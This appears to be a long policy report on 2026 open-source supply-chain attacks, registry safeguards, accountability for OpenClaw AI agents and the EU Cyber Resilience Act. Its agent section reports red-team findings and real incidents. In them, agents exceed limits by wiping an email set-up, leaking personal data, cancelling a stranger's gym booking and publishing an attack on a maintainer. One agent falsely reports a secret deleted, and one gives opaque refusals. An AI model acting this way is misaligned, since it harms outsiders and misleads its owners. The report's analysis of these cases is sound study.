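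Axios, a JavaScript library for web requests with over 100 million weekly downloads, was attacked next. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), who work for Google, attribute the attack to a financially motivated North Korean group. Axios's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, described how the attackers approached him in a post-mortem that Solar Designer (2026) quotes on a security mailing list. For about two weeks they posed as a company's founder and staff, with a convincing Slack workspace. They then held a video meeting in which a message told Saayman that some software was out of date. The supposed update gave them control of Saayman's computer. On 31 March they published Axios versions 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, which installed a program for controlling the victim's machine remotely. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) describes how another maintainer,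 DigitalBrainJS, tried to intervene but had fewer rights than the stolen account and couldn't lock it out. DigitalBrainJS contacted npm, which removed both versions about three hours after the first appeared.

### Two-factor login

Two-factor login wouldn't have stopped any of these attacks. It requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password, so it stops someone who has only guessed or bought the password.

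Automated builds can't complete a two-factor login, so registries let them publish with a token alone, and the attackers stole tokens from Cline and LiteLLM. PyPI has required two-factor login for everyone who publishes there since the start of 2024, but a stolen token works without it. Saayman had also turned on two-factor login. A hardware key, a small device that won't respond to a fake login page, protects better against phishing, but it may not help once an attacker controls a computer where its owner is already logged in.

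### Short-lived credentials tied to a build system

npm and PyPI both offer "trusted publishing", which does away with the stored token. The maintainer tells the registry once which repository and which automated job may publish a package. When that job runs, the build system vouches for it, and the registry issues a credential that soon expires. A thief who copies the credential and tries it a week later can't publish anything.

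Cline and Axios had both set up trusted publishing without disabling the older publishing method. Plate concludes from npm's records that Cline still allowed publishing by token. Axios used trusted publishing for its 1.x versions and a long-lived token for 0.x, but the attackers still published 1.14.1 directly from Saayman's account. LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing only after the attack. It had been using the build service CircleCI, which isn't among the four platforms PyPI lists as supported, so it had to move that work to GitHub.

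If Cline had disabled publishing by token, the stolen token would have been useless on 17 February. Trusted publishing is weaker against an attacker who acts while the publishing job is running. Cline's attacker had got inside that job and could probably have requested a new credential there. A compromised scanner in LiteLLM's shared environment might have done the same. Dholakia and Jaff therefore also decided to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, so that a compromised scanner can't reach the publishing step.

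### Signed records of how a package was built

With trusted publishing, the build system can also sign a record that links the finished package to its source repository and the job that built it. npm calls this record provenance, and PyPI calls it an attestation. Anyone can check the signature and see whether a release came from the usual repository and build job.

Version 2.3.0 of Cline had no such record, although earlier versions did. A monitoring system run by StepSecurity, the company behind Likhith's report, flagged the release after 14 minutes, partly because the record was missing. Axios 1.14.1 showed a similar change, since npm's data listed Saayman's account as the publisher instead of the build system. LiteLLM's users could have learned little from a missing record, because the project had not yet adopted trusted publishing.

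The record protected only people who checked it, and npm installed Cline 2.3.0 without a warning. Plate considers manual checks workable only for packages a developer chose directly. A typical program also brings in hundreds or thousands of indirect dependencies, and for those the installer would have to reject any version that lacks a record earlier versions had. This rule would have blocked Cline 2.3.0 automatically, but it would also occasionally block a release that an honest maintainer published by hand because the build system was down.

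A package with a valid record can still contain malicious code. If Cline's attacker had published from inside the nightly job, the altered package could have carried a genuine signature.

### Approval by a second person

Cline already required maintainers to approve production releases, but only in its GitHub release process. npm accepted any release published with a valid token, so the attacker didn't need that approval. Approval has to happen at the registry to stop someone with a stolen token.

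npm began to offer this on 22 May 2026, three months after the attack on Cline. Under GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), an uploaded version waits in a queue, where nobody can install it, until a maintainer approves it with two-factor login. The upload itself needs no second factor and works with any type of token, as InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026) explains, so automated builds can carry on as before.

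Staged publishing is optional. A project can restrict its trusted build job to uploading into the queue, but it also has to revoke old tokens that can publish directly. With both measures in place, the person holding Cline's token could not have released anything without also getting into a maintainer's account. The same arrangement on PyPI would have stopped the attack on LiteLLM. GitHub recommends approving releases from a trusted device. The attackers controlled Saayman's computer, so for Axios the protection would have depended on whether Saayman approved releases from a different device.

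npm's *Staged publishing* requires approval from a maintainer, and doesn't require that to be someone other than the person who uploaded the version. This makes the feature usable by a project with one maintainer, but it then adds a second step and not a second person. A strict two-person rule would have been a better defence for Axios. It would also need a delay before newly added maintainers can approve anything, since an attacker with full control of one account could otherwise appoint an accomplice.

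### A waiting period before installing

Users can also protect themselves by setting their installer to ignore any version published in the last few days. PyPI calls this a dependency cooldown and gives three days as an example. Likhith recommends a similar check and argues that people detect most such attacks within 24 hours. The spring's incidents fit that claim, including one on 27 March in which the group that attacked LiteLLM altered the package of the communications company Telnyx.

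| Package | Someone noticed after | Downloads blocked or discouraged after | Who acted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cline | 14 minutes | About 8 hours | Cline |
| Axios | About 40 minutes | About 3 hours | npm |
| LiteLLM | 1 hour 19 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes | PyPI |
| Telnyx | 1 hour 45 minutes | 3 hours 42 minutes | PyPI's automatic quarantine |

A wait of one day would have kept all four out. But users would also wait for security fixes, and attackers were exploiting Langflow's second serious flaw about 20 hours after its advisory. PyPI therefore recommends combining a waiting period with a scanner for known vulnerabilities, and notes that two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, let security updates through immediately. This exception works only if someone has published an advisory that the tools recognise, which OpenClaw's users couldn't always count on.

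Another objection, which is partly right, is that if everyone waits to install new versions, nobody will notice an attack. Automated monitoring caught the Cline release and would have done so without any users, but 13 worried users alerted PyPI to the LiteLLM attack. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) identifies the company, which used the package, as the first to report the attack. Universal waiting would work only if scanning companies and registries checked new versions during the wait.

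### What one maintainer can do, and what needs the registry

Most of these measures cost a maintainer some hours and no money.

| Safeguard | What a lone maintainer can do | What only the registry can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-factor login | Turn it on everywhere, including for email | Require it of everyone |
| Short-lived credentials | Set them up and delete every old token | Support more build systems and list all active tokens |
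| Signed build records | Publish every version with one | Block a version that unexpectedly lacks one |
| Approval | Approve releases from a separate device | Insist on a second person |
| Waiting period | Recommend it to users | Hold new versions back for inspection |

Setting up the first four would reduce a lone maintainer's dependence on one computer. In March, OpenClaw's signing keys were in a Dropbox folder, which would have given malware like that on Saayman's machine a similar opening. But a lone maintainer can't supply the second person. Axios had one, DigitalBrainJS, who was awake and knew what was happening but had too few rights. Giving two people full rights would have let DigitalBrainJS act at once.

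The registries are in the strongest position to act, because they can change a default for every project at once. GitHub, which owns npm, has partly used this power by abolishing npm's long-lived "classic" tokens, according to *NPM registry sets stage for more secure package publishing*. But npm was also partly responsible for Cline's failure, since Cline's mistake is easy to make when a page shows no active tokens while one still works. Staged publishing would have given the most protection here, but each project still has to switch it on.

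People can also report a malicious release to the registry when attackers control the project's own channels. Axios's attackers used Saayman's GitHub account to delete public warnings about the release. At LiteLLM, someone with access to the owner's account closed the public warning, and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. Reports sent directly to npm and PyPI still got through. PyPI lets certain trusted reporters trigger a quarantine without waiting for its staff, though in the Telnyx case the quarantine came nearly two hours after the first report. A non-profit foundation runs PyPI on sponsorship and donations, and people create 700 to 800 new projects there each day. The foundation can't be expected to inspect them all, but it can respond quickly to reports about packages that millions use. GitHub, which runs npm and is owned by Microsoft, has less excuse for being slow.

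### Theft compared with the xz backdoor

Publishing with stolen rights leaves traces, such as an unfamiliar publisher, a missing build record or a changed email address. Tan had genuine publishing rights, so Tan could have passed any two-factor check and approved a staged release. A three-day wait would not have helped either, because the backdoor went unnoticed for nearly five weeks.

Recovery is also easier after a theft, because the honest maintainers are still there and the source is usually clean. LiteLLM's developers checked their last 20 versions against the repository within three days. On 30 March, six days after the attack, they released a clean version built by a new system. At xz the repository was suspect, and Collin needed two months to review it.

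LiteLLM's users may still have fared worse than xz's, because the altered package went directly to machines that held many API keys. PyPI warns that attackers use stolen keys to compromise more packages, as happened when the Trivy compromise led to LiteLLM's. A LiteLLM user who doesn't replace stolen keys may therefore expose the users of another project.

Stealing publishing rights is easier than infiltrating a project while maintainers leave old tokens active. As projects delete those tokens, attackers will have more reason to manipulate the maintainers themselves. The group that targeted Axios has already done this, inventing a company and spending two weeks on one person.

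## Who answers for what a running agent does

The safeguards at npm and PyPI help users get the code that a project's maintainers meant to publish. But an agent running exactly that code can still send its owner's email to a stranger, or harm someone who has never installed OpenClaw. In such cases the framework may have no bug, and it is harder to say whose job it was to prevent the harm.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

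In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Each agent ran on its own rented virtual machine and had an email account, a place on a Discord server and one owner. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers who didn't own the agents wrote to them, impersonated their owners, and tried flattery, false urgency and guilt. They wanted to find out whether serious failures were possible, which required only one example of each, and did not measure how often agents fail.

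The best-known failure involved an agent called Ash. Natalie Shapira gave it a made-up password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, but Shapira kept pressing until it proposed resetting its whole email set-up, asked her to confirm, and went ahead. Ash's owner, Chris Wendler, had to reinstall the mail software by hand. Ash had reported that the secret was deleted, but the email was still in the mailbox at the email provider.

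| What went wrong | Model | What the outsider needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ash wiped its own email set-up | Kimi K2.5 | A way to write to the agent, which could run shell commands |
| Ash listed 124 emails for an outsider | Kimi K2.5 | A way to write to the agent |
| Jarvis disclosed a Social Security number and a bank account number | Kimi K2.5 | A way to write to the agent |
| Ash accepted an impostor and deleted its own memory files | Kimi K2.5 | The owner's display name and a new private channel |
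| Ash followed orders added to a "constitution" it had helped write | Kimi K2.5 | A linked document that the outsider could edit |
| Doug and Mira ran file commands for an outsider | Claude Opus 4.6 | A way to write to the agents, which could run shell commands |

Most of these failures involved Kimi K2.5, but the experiment doesn't compare the models fairly, because Ash alone appears in half of the sixteen case studies. Some details are also uncertain. Shapira and colleagues reported in the paper's first version that two agents exchanged messages in a loop for at least nine days, but on the project's website, which they built from the agents' logs, they give the duration as about an hour.

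The paper doesn't decide whether the blame for Ash's email lies with the outsider who asked, the agent, the owner who hadn't restricted access, the framework's developers or the company that trained the model. It uses "responsibility" only for people and institutions, so the agent can be ruled out. It concludes that current designs make responsibility neither clear nor enforceable. At a minimum, it calls for builders and deployers to explain what human oversight exists, what it can plausibly achieve and which failures remain.

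### Whether the guardrails were off

Steinberger complained in OpenClaw's security post that the researchers had used "sudo mode" (administrator rights), disabled the guardrails and left out the sandbox, then written up the results "as if this is what users get out of the box". He also objected that they had opened the agents to people the owners had no reason to trust, when the maintainers' trust model assumes one trusted person per agent.

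The paper's first version, from 23 February, partly supports him. Shapira and colleagues listed unrestricted shell access and the lack of tool restrictions among their own "project-specific choices", so a careful reader could tell that these weren't OpenClaw's defaults. But they didn't mention in the main text that OpenClaw's developers advised against such a set-up, and they wrote of "realistic deployment settings" in the abstract. They also asked whether the fault lay with the framework developers "who gave the agent unrestricted shell access", although they had granted that access themselves.

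In a later web version, Shapira and colleagues added that the shell access was "in contrast to the default settings". They also acknowledged that they hadn't followed OpenClaw's security recommendations, and called their set-up a "homebrewed" multi-user system. These additions answer most of Steinberger's complaint about the paper, but they came after the news coverage.

His own description is also a little unfair. Only some of the agents had administrator rights, and all of them ran on machines with no personal files. In that respect the experiment was safer than a default OpenClaw installation on an ordinary laptop, where the agent could access every file and credential.

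OpenClaw's defaults in February gave an agent much of the same power. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of that month's code, describes a default agent that could run programs and had broad access to the host computer. The main difference was probably the approval prompt that depthfirst described, which might have given Wendler a chance to save Ash's email. The maintainers have since turned that prompt off by default for single operators, so the ordinary installation is now closer to the one Steinberger criticised.

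Steinberger's point about sharing explains more of the failures than his point about guardrails. Every attack in the table depended on an outsider being able to reach the agent, while hardly any depended on administrator rights. Following OpenClaw's advice against sharing would have prevented many of these attacks, but it can't prevent them all, because an agent that answers email takes messages from anyone who knows the address. Shapira filled up one mail server just by sending more than ten emails with large attachments.

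Some ordinary operators take similar risks. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw from January to July 2026 and found 162 that described concrete security concerns. One post described an exposed gateway, a disabled sandbox, unencrypted credentials and poor logging. People who post about security problems aren't a random sample of users, so the posts don't show how common such installations are, but they do suggest that the researchers' choices weren't far-fetched.

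### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Unlike the people in the experiment, Scott Shambaugh never agreed to take part in one. He helps maintain matplotlib, the Python charting library. In February 2026 an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement for an issue the project had labelled "Good first issue", and Shambaugh closed the proposal.

The account belonged to an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, which then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of "gatekeeping". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post as saying he had decided "that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy. The agent linked to the post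 in the matplotlib discussion. An apology followed, but the post stayed online.

The operator came forward anonymously six days later. Shambaugh quotes the operator's account at length in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator called the project a social experiment to find out whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had instructions to look for bugs, submit fixes and blog often. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the complaints began, the operator's only correction was "you should act more professional".

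The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, the file in which OpenClaw stores an agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to stand down and to champion free speech, along with the rule "Don't be an asshole". The operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. OpenClaw's default version of the file invites the agent to edit it, so the agent may have written those lines.

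Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. The agent had been active for 59 hours straight and published long, error-filled posts faster than a person could have researched them. But no outsider has seen the operator's messages to it. Willison thought at the time that an OpenClaw agent might well do this on its own, but that an operator could also easily have prompted it.

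In either case, the operator could have prevented the attack more easily than anyone else, by reading one post before it was published or by telling the agent not to write about individual people. The operator could also have taken the post down on the first day.

OpenClaw's maintainers could have made SOUL.md read-only for the agent. They already treat it as a vulnerability if an agent changes gateway settings reserved for its operator, yet an agent can rewrite the file that shapes how it treats other people. A locked file would have helped only if the agent had added the harmful lines. Spelling mistakes such as "Your a scientific programming God!" suggest that a person wrote at least some of them.

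It isn't publicly known which company's model wrote the post, because the operator switched between several providers so that none of them had the full picture. But a provider could still prevent an attack like this, because the model that wrote the post must have received Shambaugh's name and some account of the rejection. A developer could train its models not to research and publish attacks on private individuals unless a person has asked for one. The limit is hard to set, since anyone may criticise a maintainer's decision, and a model that refused all criticism of named people would be of little use to a journalist.

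### The gym's waiting list

On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that a man named Andrew had used OpenClaw to book gym classes. He works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes how the agent first found a flaw that let it book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

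Later, Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. According to its answer, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI Genie in the Wild*, the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and the agent had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". The cancellation worked, so Andrew moved up to third. He asked the agent to undo the cancellation, and it replied, "bad news — I can't add them back" (Engadget, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*).

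The developer of the booking software could have prevented this with a routine check that a customer owns the reservation they are cancelling. Without that check, any customer with some technical skill could have removed the same person. But the flaw had apparently done no known harm until an agent searched for a way to move one man up a queue.

Andrew had asked the agent a question, and it responded by taking action. He could have told it beforehand not to change anything that affected other customers, and the bookings beyond the gym's limit should have warned him that it didn't always follow the rules. ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, stresses that he never explicitly approved the removal. Andrew said he didn't beat himself up about it but took it as a warning to use the agent responsibly.

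OpenClaw's maintainers would have found it harder to prevent. The framework could ask for approval before any request that changes data on someone else's website, but that includes booking a class. Andrew would have seen prompts for every ordinary booking and might soon have approved them without looking. If the prompt had shown only a reservation number, he wouldn't have known that the reservation belonged to a stranger.

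Anthropic, the model's developer, was in a better position. Willison (2026) notes that the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Doug and Mira had used in February. In its message, the agent described the missing check and identified the reservation as another person's, so it had enough information to report the flaw and leave the reservation alone. Anthropic could train its models to do that. Neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software responded to Engadget's request for comment.

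### Operators, defaults and refusals

An operator chooses the framework, the model, the accounts and the instructions, benefits from the agent's work, and can switch it off. That is a strong argument for holding the operator responsible first. IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, takes a similar view in its guidance on OpenClaw. It describes the built-in security controls as limited and tells users to be prepared to add guardrails themselves. For the guidance, IMDA drew on the experience of companies including Microsoft and Tencent, both of which also help develop OpenClaw.

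But operators have much more reason to protect themselves than to protect strangers. MJ Rathbun's operator ran the agent on an isolated machine with its own accounts so that it couldn't leak the operator's personal data, but this didn't protect Shambaugh. OpenClaw's advice also mainly protects the owner. Sandboxes, separate credentials and the rule of one trusted person per agent limit what an outsider can do to the owner, but they do little to prevent the agent from harming other people.

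Many operators never choose their settings, as the tens of thousands of gateways that people put online without a password suggest, so responsibility also falls on the people who pick the defaults. A maintainer who changes a default changes the behaviour of every new installation whose owner leaves it alone. A default can't stop a determined operator or cover every website, but it can make carelessness less dangerous, for example by saving an agent's public posts as drafts until the owner approves them. MJ Rathbun's operator, who didn't want to answer questions, might have turned that setting off, but that would have been a deliberate choice.

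The model's developer can protect people whom neither the operator nor the maintainers considered, because a well-trained model behaves the same way under any framework. The experiment provides some evidence that this can work. Ash rejected more than fourteen disguised commands, and in another test the agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email. But refusals were inconsistent. When Shapira asked Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied, although they used the same model and had the same owner.

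A provider's refusals can also harm the operator. Quinn, one of the Kimi agents, repeatedly stopped with "An unknown error occurred" when its owner asked about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. The owner couldn't tell that the topic had caused the error. A provider that blocks a request should at least say so. Operators who dislike one company's refusals can switch to another model, or download one and run it where no company can see what it does.

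The operator therefore answers for the instructions and for watching the results, the maintainers for what happens by default, and the model's developer for how the agent treats people who aren't its users. In the matplotlib case, most of the blame falls on the operator, who told the agent not to ask. In the gym case, more of it falls on Anthropic and the developer of the booking software, because Andrew asked an innocent question.

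### Tracing an agent to its operator

For the first few days after the attack, Shambaugh had nobody to complain to except the agent. Shapira and colleagues review several proposals that would help. Shavit and colleagues suggested in 2023 that every agent have a unique identifier traceable to a person, and that someone always be able to interrupt it. Noam Kolt proposes activity logs and real-time monitoring. Alan Chan and colleagues propose shared protocols, like those that secure web connections, for linking an action to an agent or a person, reporting incidents and reversing the damage. The American standards agency NIST made agent identity a priority of an initiative it announced in February 2026.

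If GitHub had required an identifier for every agent's account, and a registrar had kept the operator's name and contact details, Shambaugh could have sent a complaint through the registrar on the day of the attack. The operator would have received it without having to reveal their name publicly. If the operator had ignored it, GitHub could have suspended all the agents registered to the same person. A court could have ordered the registrar to disclose the name.

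An identifier built into OpenClaw wouldn't be enough, because anyone can remove it from open-source code. Websites would have to require one, but they can't reliably tell agents from people. Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University study estimating that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant only for agents. Conversely, an operator can avoid registration by passing an agent off as a person. If websites responded by checking everyone's identity, much of the burden would fall on honest volunteers who contribute under pseudonyms.

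Knowing who the operator is also doesn't establish what the operator did. Even if MJ Rathbun's operator gave a name, Shambaugh would still have only his odds of 75, 20 and 5%. To find out what the operator did, an investigator would need the messages between the operator and the agent. The operator could easily edit their own copy. Model companies' records would be more trustworthy, but the operator had spread the work over several companies, so the investigator would have to collect records from each.

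Tracing would have mattered less at the gym, where the agent was booking for a known customer. The person at the top of the list needed a way to get their place back. Chan and colleagues propose reversal mechanisms for this purpose, but the booking system apparently gave the agent no way to restore the place.

### Limits on using OpenClaw

Some organisations prefer to keep OpenClaw out. *Open season* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Gartner, a technology research firm, classified it as an "unacceptable cybersecurity risk". Chinese authorities and some employers have restricted its use, while governments elsewhere have issued advice instead. Singapore's guidance recommends giving an agent only the access it needs and having a person oversee it. The day after ABC's report, ASD used the gym incident to repeat its warning that agents may find shortcuts their users never intended.

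An employer can enforce a ban on computers it owns, and the ban protects its data. A ban would probably not have helped Shambaugh or the person on the waiting list, since both agents seem to have been private experiments. Employers may have more influence through OpenClaw's maintainers, who designed version 2.0 for teams and companies and have to satisfy those customers' security departments. Those departments will mostly ask for settings that keep company data inside the company. Requiring agents to get approval before they publish anything about a named person would protect outsiders, but few customers have a reason to ask for that until one of their own agents embarrasses them.

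## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and its category of open-source steward

A law can require safeguards that vendors and volunteers might otherwise decide aren't worth the trouble. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires companies, wherever they are based, to secure the software and connected hardware they supply in the EU and to keep repairing it. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but most of its duties apply only from 11 December 2027. Organisations that support open-source projects have separate, lighter duties.

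On 27 July 2026 the European Commission published guidance on how it interprets the Act. The guidance isn't binding, but national regulators will probably follow it. The March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Manufacturers, stewards and everyone else

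A manufacturer is a person or organisation that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name or trademark. The product can be free, but the Act covers only products supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". A person who gives software away with no commercial purpose therefore has none of a manufacturer's duties.

An open-source steward is a legal person, such as a company, foundation or registered association, that is not the product's manufacturer but gives an open-source product sustained support and ensures its viability. The software must be intended for commercial activities, for example as a component of products that other companies sell. The recitals, which are explanatory notes before the Act's articles, include hosting the code, governing the project and steering its development as examples of support.

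The Act places no duties on people who contribute code to a project they don't control, or on sites such as GitHub and npm when they merely host software. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's account of the July guidance, explains that the Commission assigns responsibility for an open-source program to the people or organisations that publish it and control its releases. A volunteer who has sent OpenClaw a hundred patches isn't responsible for it if somebody else controls its releases.

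Under the Act, an individual can be a manufacturer but not a steward. The Act therefore imposes no duties on an unpaid maintainer working alone, even when millions of people depend on their work. Lasse Collin would have had no duties when he let Jia Tan publish xz, although Linux distributions around the world relied on it, and Steinberger would have had none while he ran OpenClaw himself at a loss. This exemption makes sense because a volunteer threatened with legal duties can stop publishing, which would leave users with no fixes.

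### When free software is a commercial activity

How a project makes money usually determines whether its maintainer has a manufacturer's duties. Orrick and the magazine Open Source For You describe how the Commission, in its guidance, distinguishes maintainers who have these duties from those who don't.

| What the publisher does | Commercial activity? |
| --- | --- |
| Charges for the software | Yes |
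| Gives the software away to make money from other products or services | Yes |
| Requires users' personal data for purposes such as advertising | Yes |
| Gives access or essential updates only to donors | Yes, because the donation is really a price |
| Accepts voluntary donations or sponsorship | Not in itself |
| Offers optional paid support, training or consulting | Not in itself |

The Commission's guidance is more favourable to maintainers than the recitals are. Recital 15 lists donations above a project's costs and support sold for more than it costs to provide as possible signs of commercial activity. According to Orrick, the Commission now accepts that a donation link doesn't show an intention to make a profit, even if donations exceed costs, and that offering optional paid support doesn't make the software commercial. A court could still read the recital more strictly, so the position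 of a maintainer with a large surplus is less certain than it appears in the table.

A non-profit organisation can develop open-source software without counting as commercial if its rules ensure that all earnings after costs go to its non-profit aims.

Many companies publish a free edition of a program and sell a fuller one. Such a company is the manufacturer of the paid edition and has a steward's duties for the free one. If an individual does the same, the free edition is outside the Act, so the duties for identical free software can depend on whether its publisher has set up a company.

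### What manufacturers owe, and what they must send upstream

A manufacturer must assess a product's security risks before supplying it. The product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities and be secure in its default settings, where the risk assessment shows that these requirements apply. The manufacturer must then handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. National authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

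These duties extend to open-source code inside the product. Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to check components from other suppliers, including free ones, so that they don't compromise the product's security. Recital 34 suggests four checks:

- whether the component carries the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity
- whether it receives regular security updates
- whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it
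- whether it passes additional security tests

OpenClaw would do very well on the second check and poorly on the third. A component that nobody has examined would pass the third. The checks also don't cover who can publish the component or how many people understand it. CPANSec, a security group for the Perl programming language, told the Commission that manufacturers should also have to consider a project's long-term sustainability. That would give a company a legal reason to worry about a project that depends on one person, and perhaps to pay for a second maintainer.

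When a manufacturer finds a flaw in a component, Article 13(6) requires it to tell whoever maintains the component and to fix the flaw in its own product. If it has written a fix, it must share the code or documentation with the maintainer. This should help with Steinberger's complaint that vulnerability reports rarely include a usable fix. However, a maintainer with no duties of their own can ignore the report, reject the fix, or find a flaw and not tell the companies that use the code.

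A manufacturer can't rely on a maintainer's decision that something isn't a vulnerability. OpenClaw's maintainers, for example, mostly rule prompt injection out of scope. If prompt injection exposed customers' mail in a product built on OpenClaw, the company selling the product would still have to judge the risk for itself. An authority could also challenge the company over default settings it kept from OpenClaw, such as disabled approval prompts.

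OpenClaw's one-month support periods would also cause trouble for such a company, because a product supported for five years could outlast about sixty extended-stable lines. The company could backport the fixes itself. Article 13(10) also allows a manufacturer that has substantially changed its software to fix flaws only in the latest version, provided that customers can move to it without paying for the new version or for changes to their systems. For a program that changes as quickly as OpenClaw, moving customers to newer versions is probably more realistic than maintaining five-year-old code.

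### What a steward owes

Article 24 gives stewards three duties. They must have a written cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain attacks.

The policy has to encourage secure development and effective handling of vulnerabilities. It must cover how developers document and fix flaws, and it must promote the sharing of information about them. Authorities can ask to see the policy. OpenClaw's security policy and release rules already contain much of this, so the OpenClaw Foundation might need little more than a document that combines them. The Act doesn't require a steward to fix a flaw by a certain date, have a second person approve releases or support old versions for any length of time.

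A steward's reporting duty is narrower than a manufacturer's. It must report exploited vulnerabilities only to the extent that it is involved in developing the software, so a foundation that only keeps a project's bank account and trademark would have little to report. It must report a severe security incident only if the incident affects systems it provides for development. If attackers stole a publishing credential from a build server that a foundation ran and used it to release malicious code, much as happened to LiteLLM, the foundation would have to report the theft and warn users. The duty is less clear if the project uses GitHub's build service, because the foundation may have configured that service without providing it.

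Authorities can't fine stewards for breaching the Act. The European Union's legislators worded this exemption badly in the text published in 2024, making it an exception to paragraphs 3 to 9 of Article 64 although the fines for failing to report are in paragraph 2. Read literally, the exemption would leave stewards open to those fines. But the legislators also used it to protect small manufacturers who miss the 24-hour reporting deadline, which is punishable only under paragraph 2, so they must have meant the exemption to cover that paragraph too. In Recital 120, they confirm that stewards pay no fines "for any infringement" and ask member states not to create other financial penalties for them.

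An authority can order a steward to correct a failure but cannot fine it for refusing. A foundation that depends on donations would probably comply anyway, because companies that do face fines would hesitate to use its software after a public reprimand.

### Reports within 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days

The reporting duty covers "actively exploited" vulnerabilities, meaning those that an attacker has used, according to reliable evidence. A flaw that a researcher reports privately doesn't qualify just because it is serious. Most of the 535 flaws that OpenClaw published by the end of April would probably not have needed a report.

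Suppose a company sells a product built on OpenClaw and learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that attackers are using a flaw in it. The company releases a fix on Friday.

| Report | Deadline | In this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | 24 hours after learning of the attack | Tuesday, 9 a.m. |
| Notification describing the flaw, the attack and any countermeasures | 72 hours after learning of the attack | Thursday, 9 a.m. |
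| Final report with severity, impact and details of the fix | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Friday two weeks after the fix |

A severe incident, such as malicious code in a release, has the same first two deadlines, but its final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

The company files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to a national emergency response team, which forwards it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. Early reports may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, so in exceptional cases the national team can delay forwarding them.

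The company must also tell affected users about the flaw and what they can do. For many customers this will matter more than the reports to the authorities. Cline's users, for instance, needed to know within hours that they had an altered version.

The 14-day deadline for the final report starts when a fix or workaround becomes available, not when the flaw is discovered. Manufacturers have a separate duty to fix vulnerabilities without delay, but stewards don't, so a steward whose project never produced a fix or workaround would never owe a final report.

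### When stewards have to start reporting

Manufacturers have had to send these reports since 11 September 2026, including for products they supplied before that date. Official summaries differ on whether stewards have had to as well. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a government page updated on the day the duty began, states that "all entities must now report". ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* gives the September date for manufacturers and adds that stewards must report too, but gives no date for them. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting mentions only manufacturers. The trade publication TechTarget includes stewards among those who had to begin in September.

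The Act's text indicates that stewards' obligations start on 11 December 2027. Under Article 71, the Act applies from that date, with two exceptions. Article 14, on reporting by manufacturers, applies from 11 September 2026, and the rules on bodies that assess products apply from 11 June 2026. Stewards' reporting duties come only from Article 24(3), which extends parts of Article 14 to them, and Article 24 isn't among the exceptions. *Art. 24 CRA*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's annotated copy of the article, also gives the December 2027 date.

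Article 24 need not apply from September 2026, although there is a respectable argument that it does. Article 71's list of early provisions can't be complete, because it omits the definitions in Article 3 and the reporting platform in Article 16, which manufacturers need in order to report. Recital 126 also refers to "the reporting obligations" in general as starting in September 2026. But manufacturers can report whether or not stewards do, so the gaps in the list don't require Article 24 to apply early. Recital 126 doesn't require it either, because a recital can help to explain an article but can't impose a duty that the articles postpone.

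The Commission's July 2026 guidance "changes no obligation and no date", according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law. Unless a court decides otherwise, stewards have no duty to report for another year.

A foundation can use the later date only if it is a steward. If it is a manufacturer, it has had to report since September. An organisation that is unsure which it is, and learns of an attack on its software, would do better to report voluntarily than to argue about its role while users are at risk.

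### Five parties under the Act

The examples below apply these roles to particular people and organisations. The statuses given follow from the Act and the guidance, but no court has tested them.

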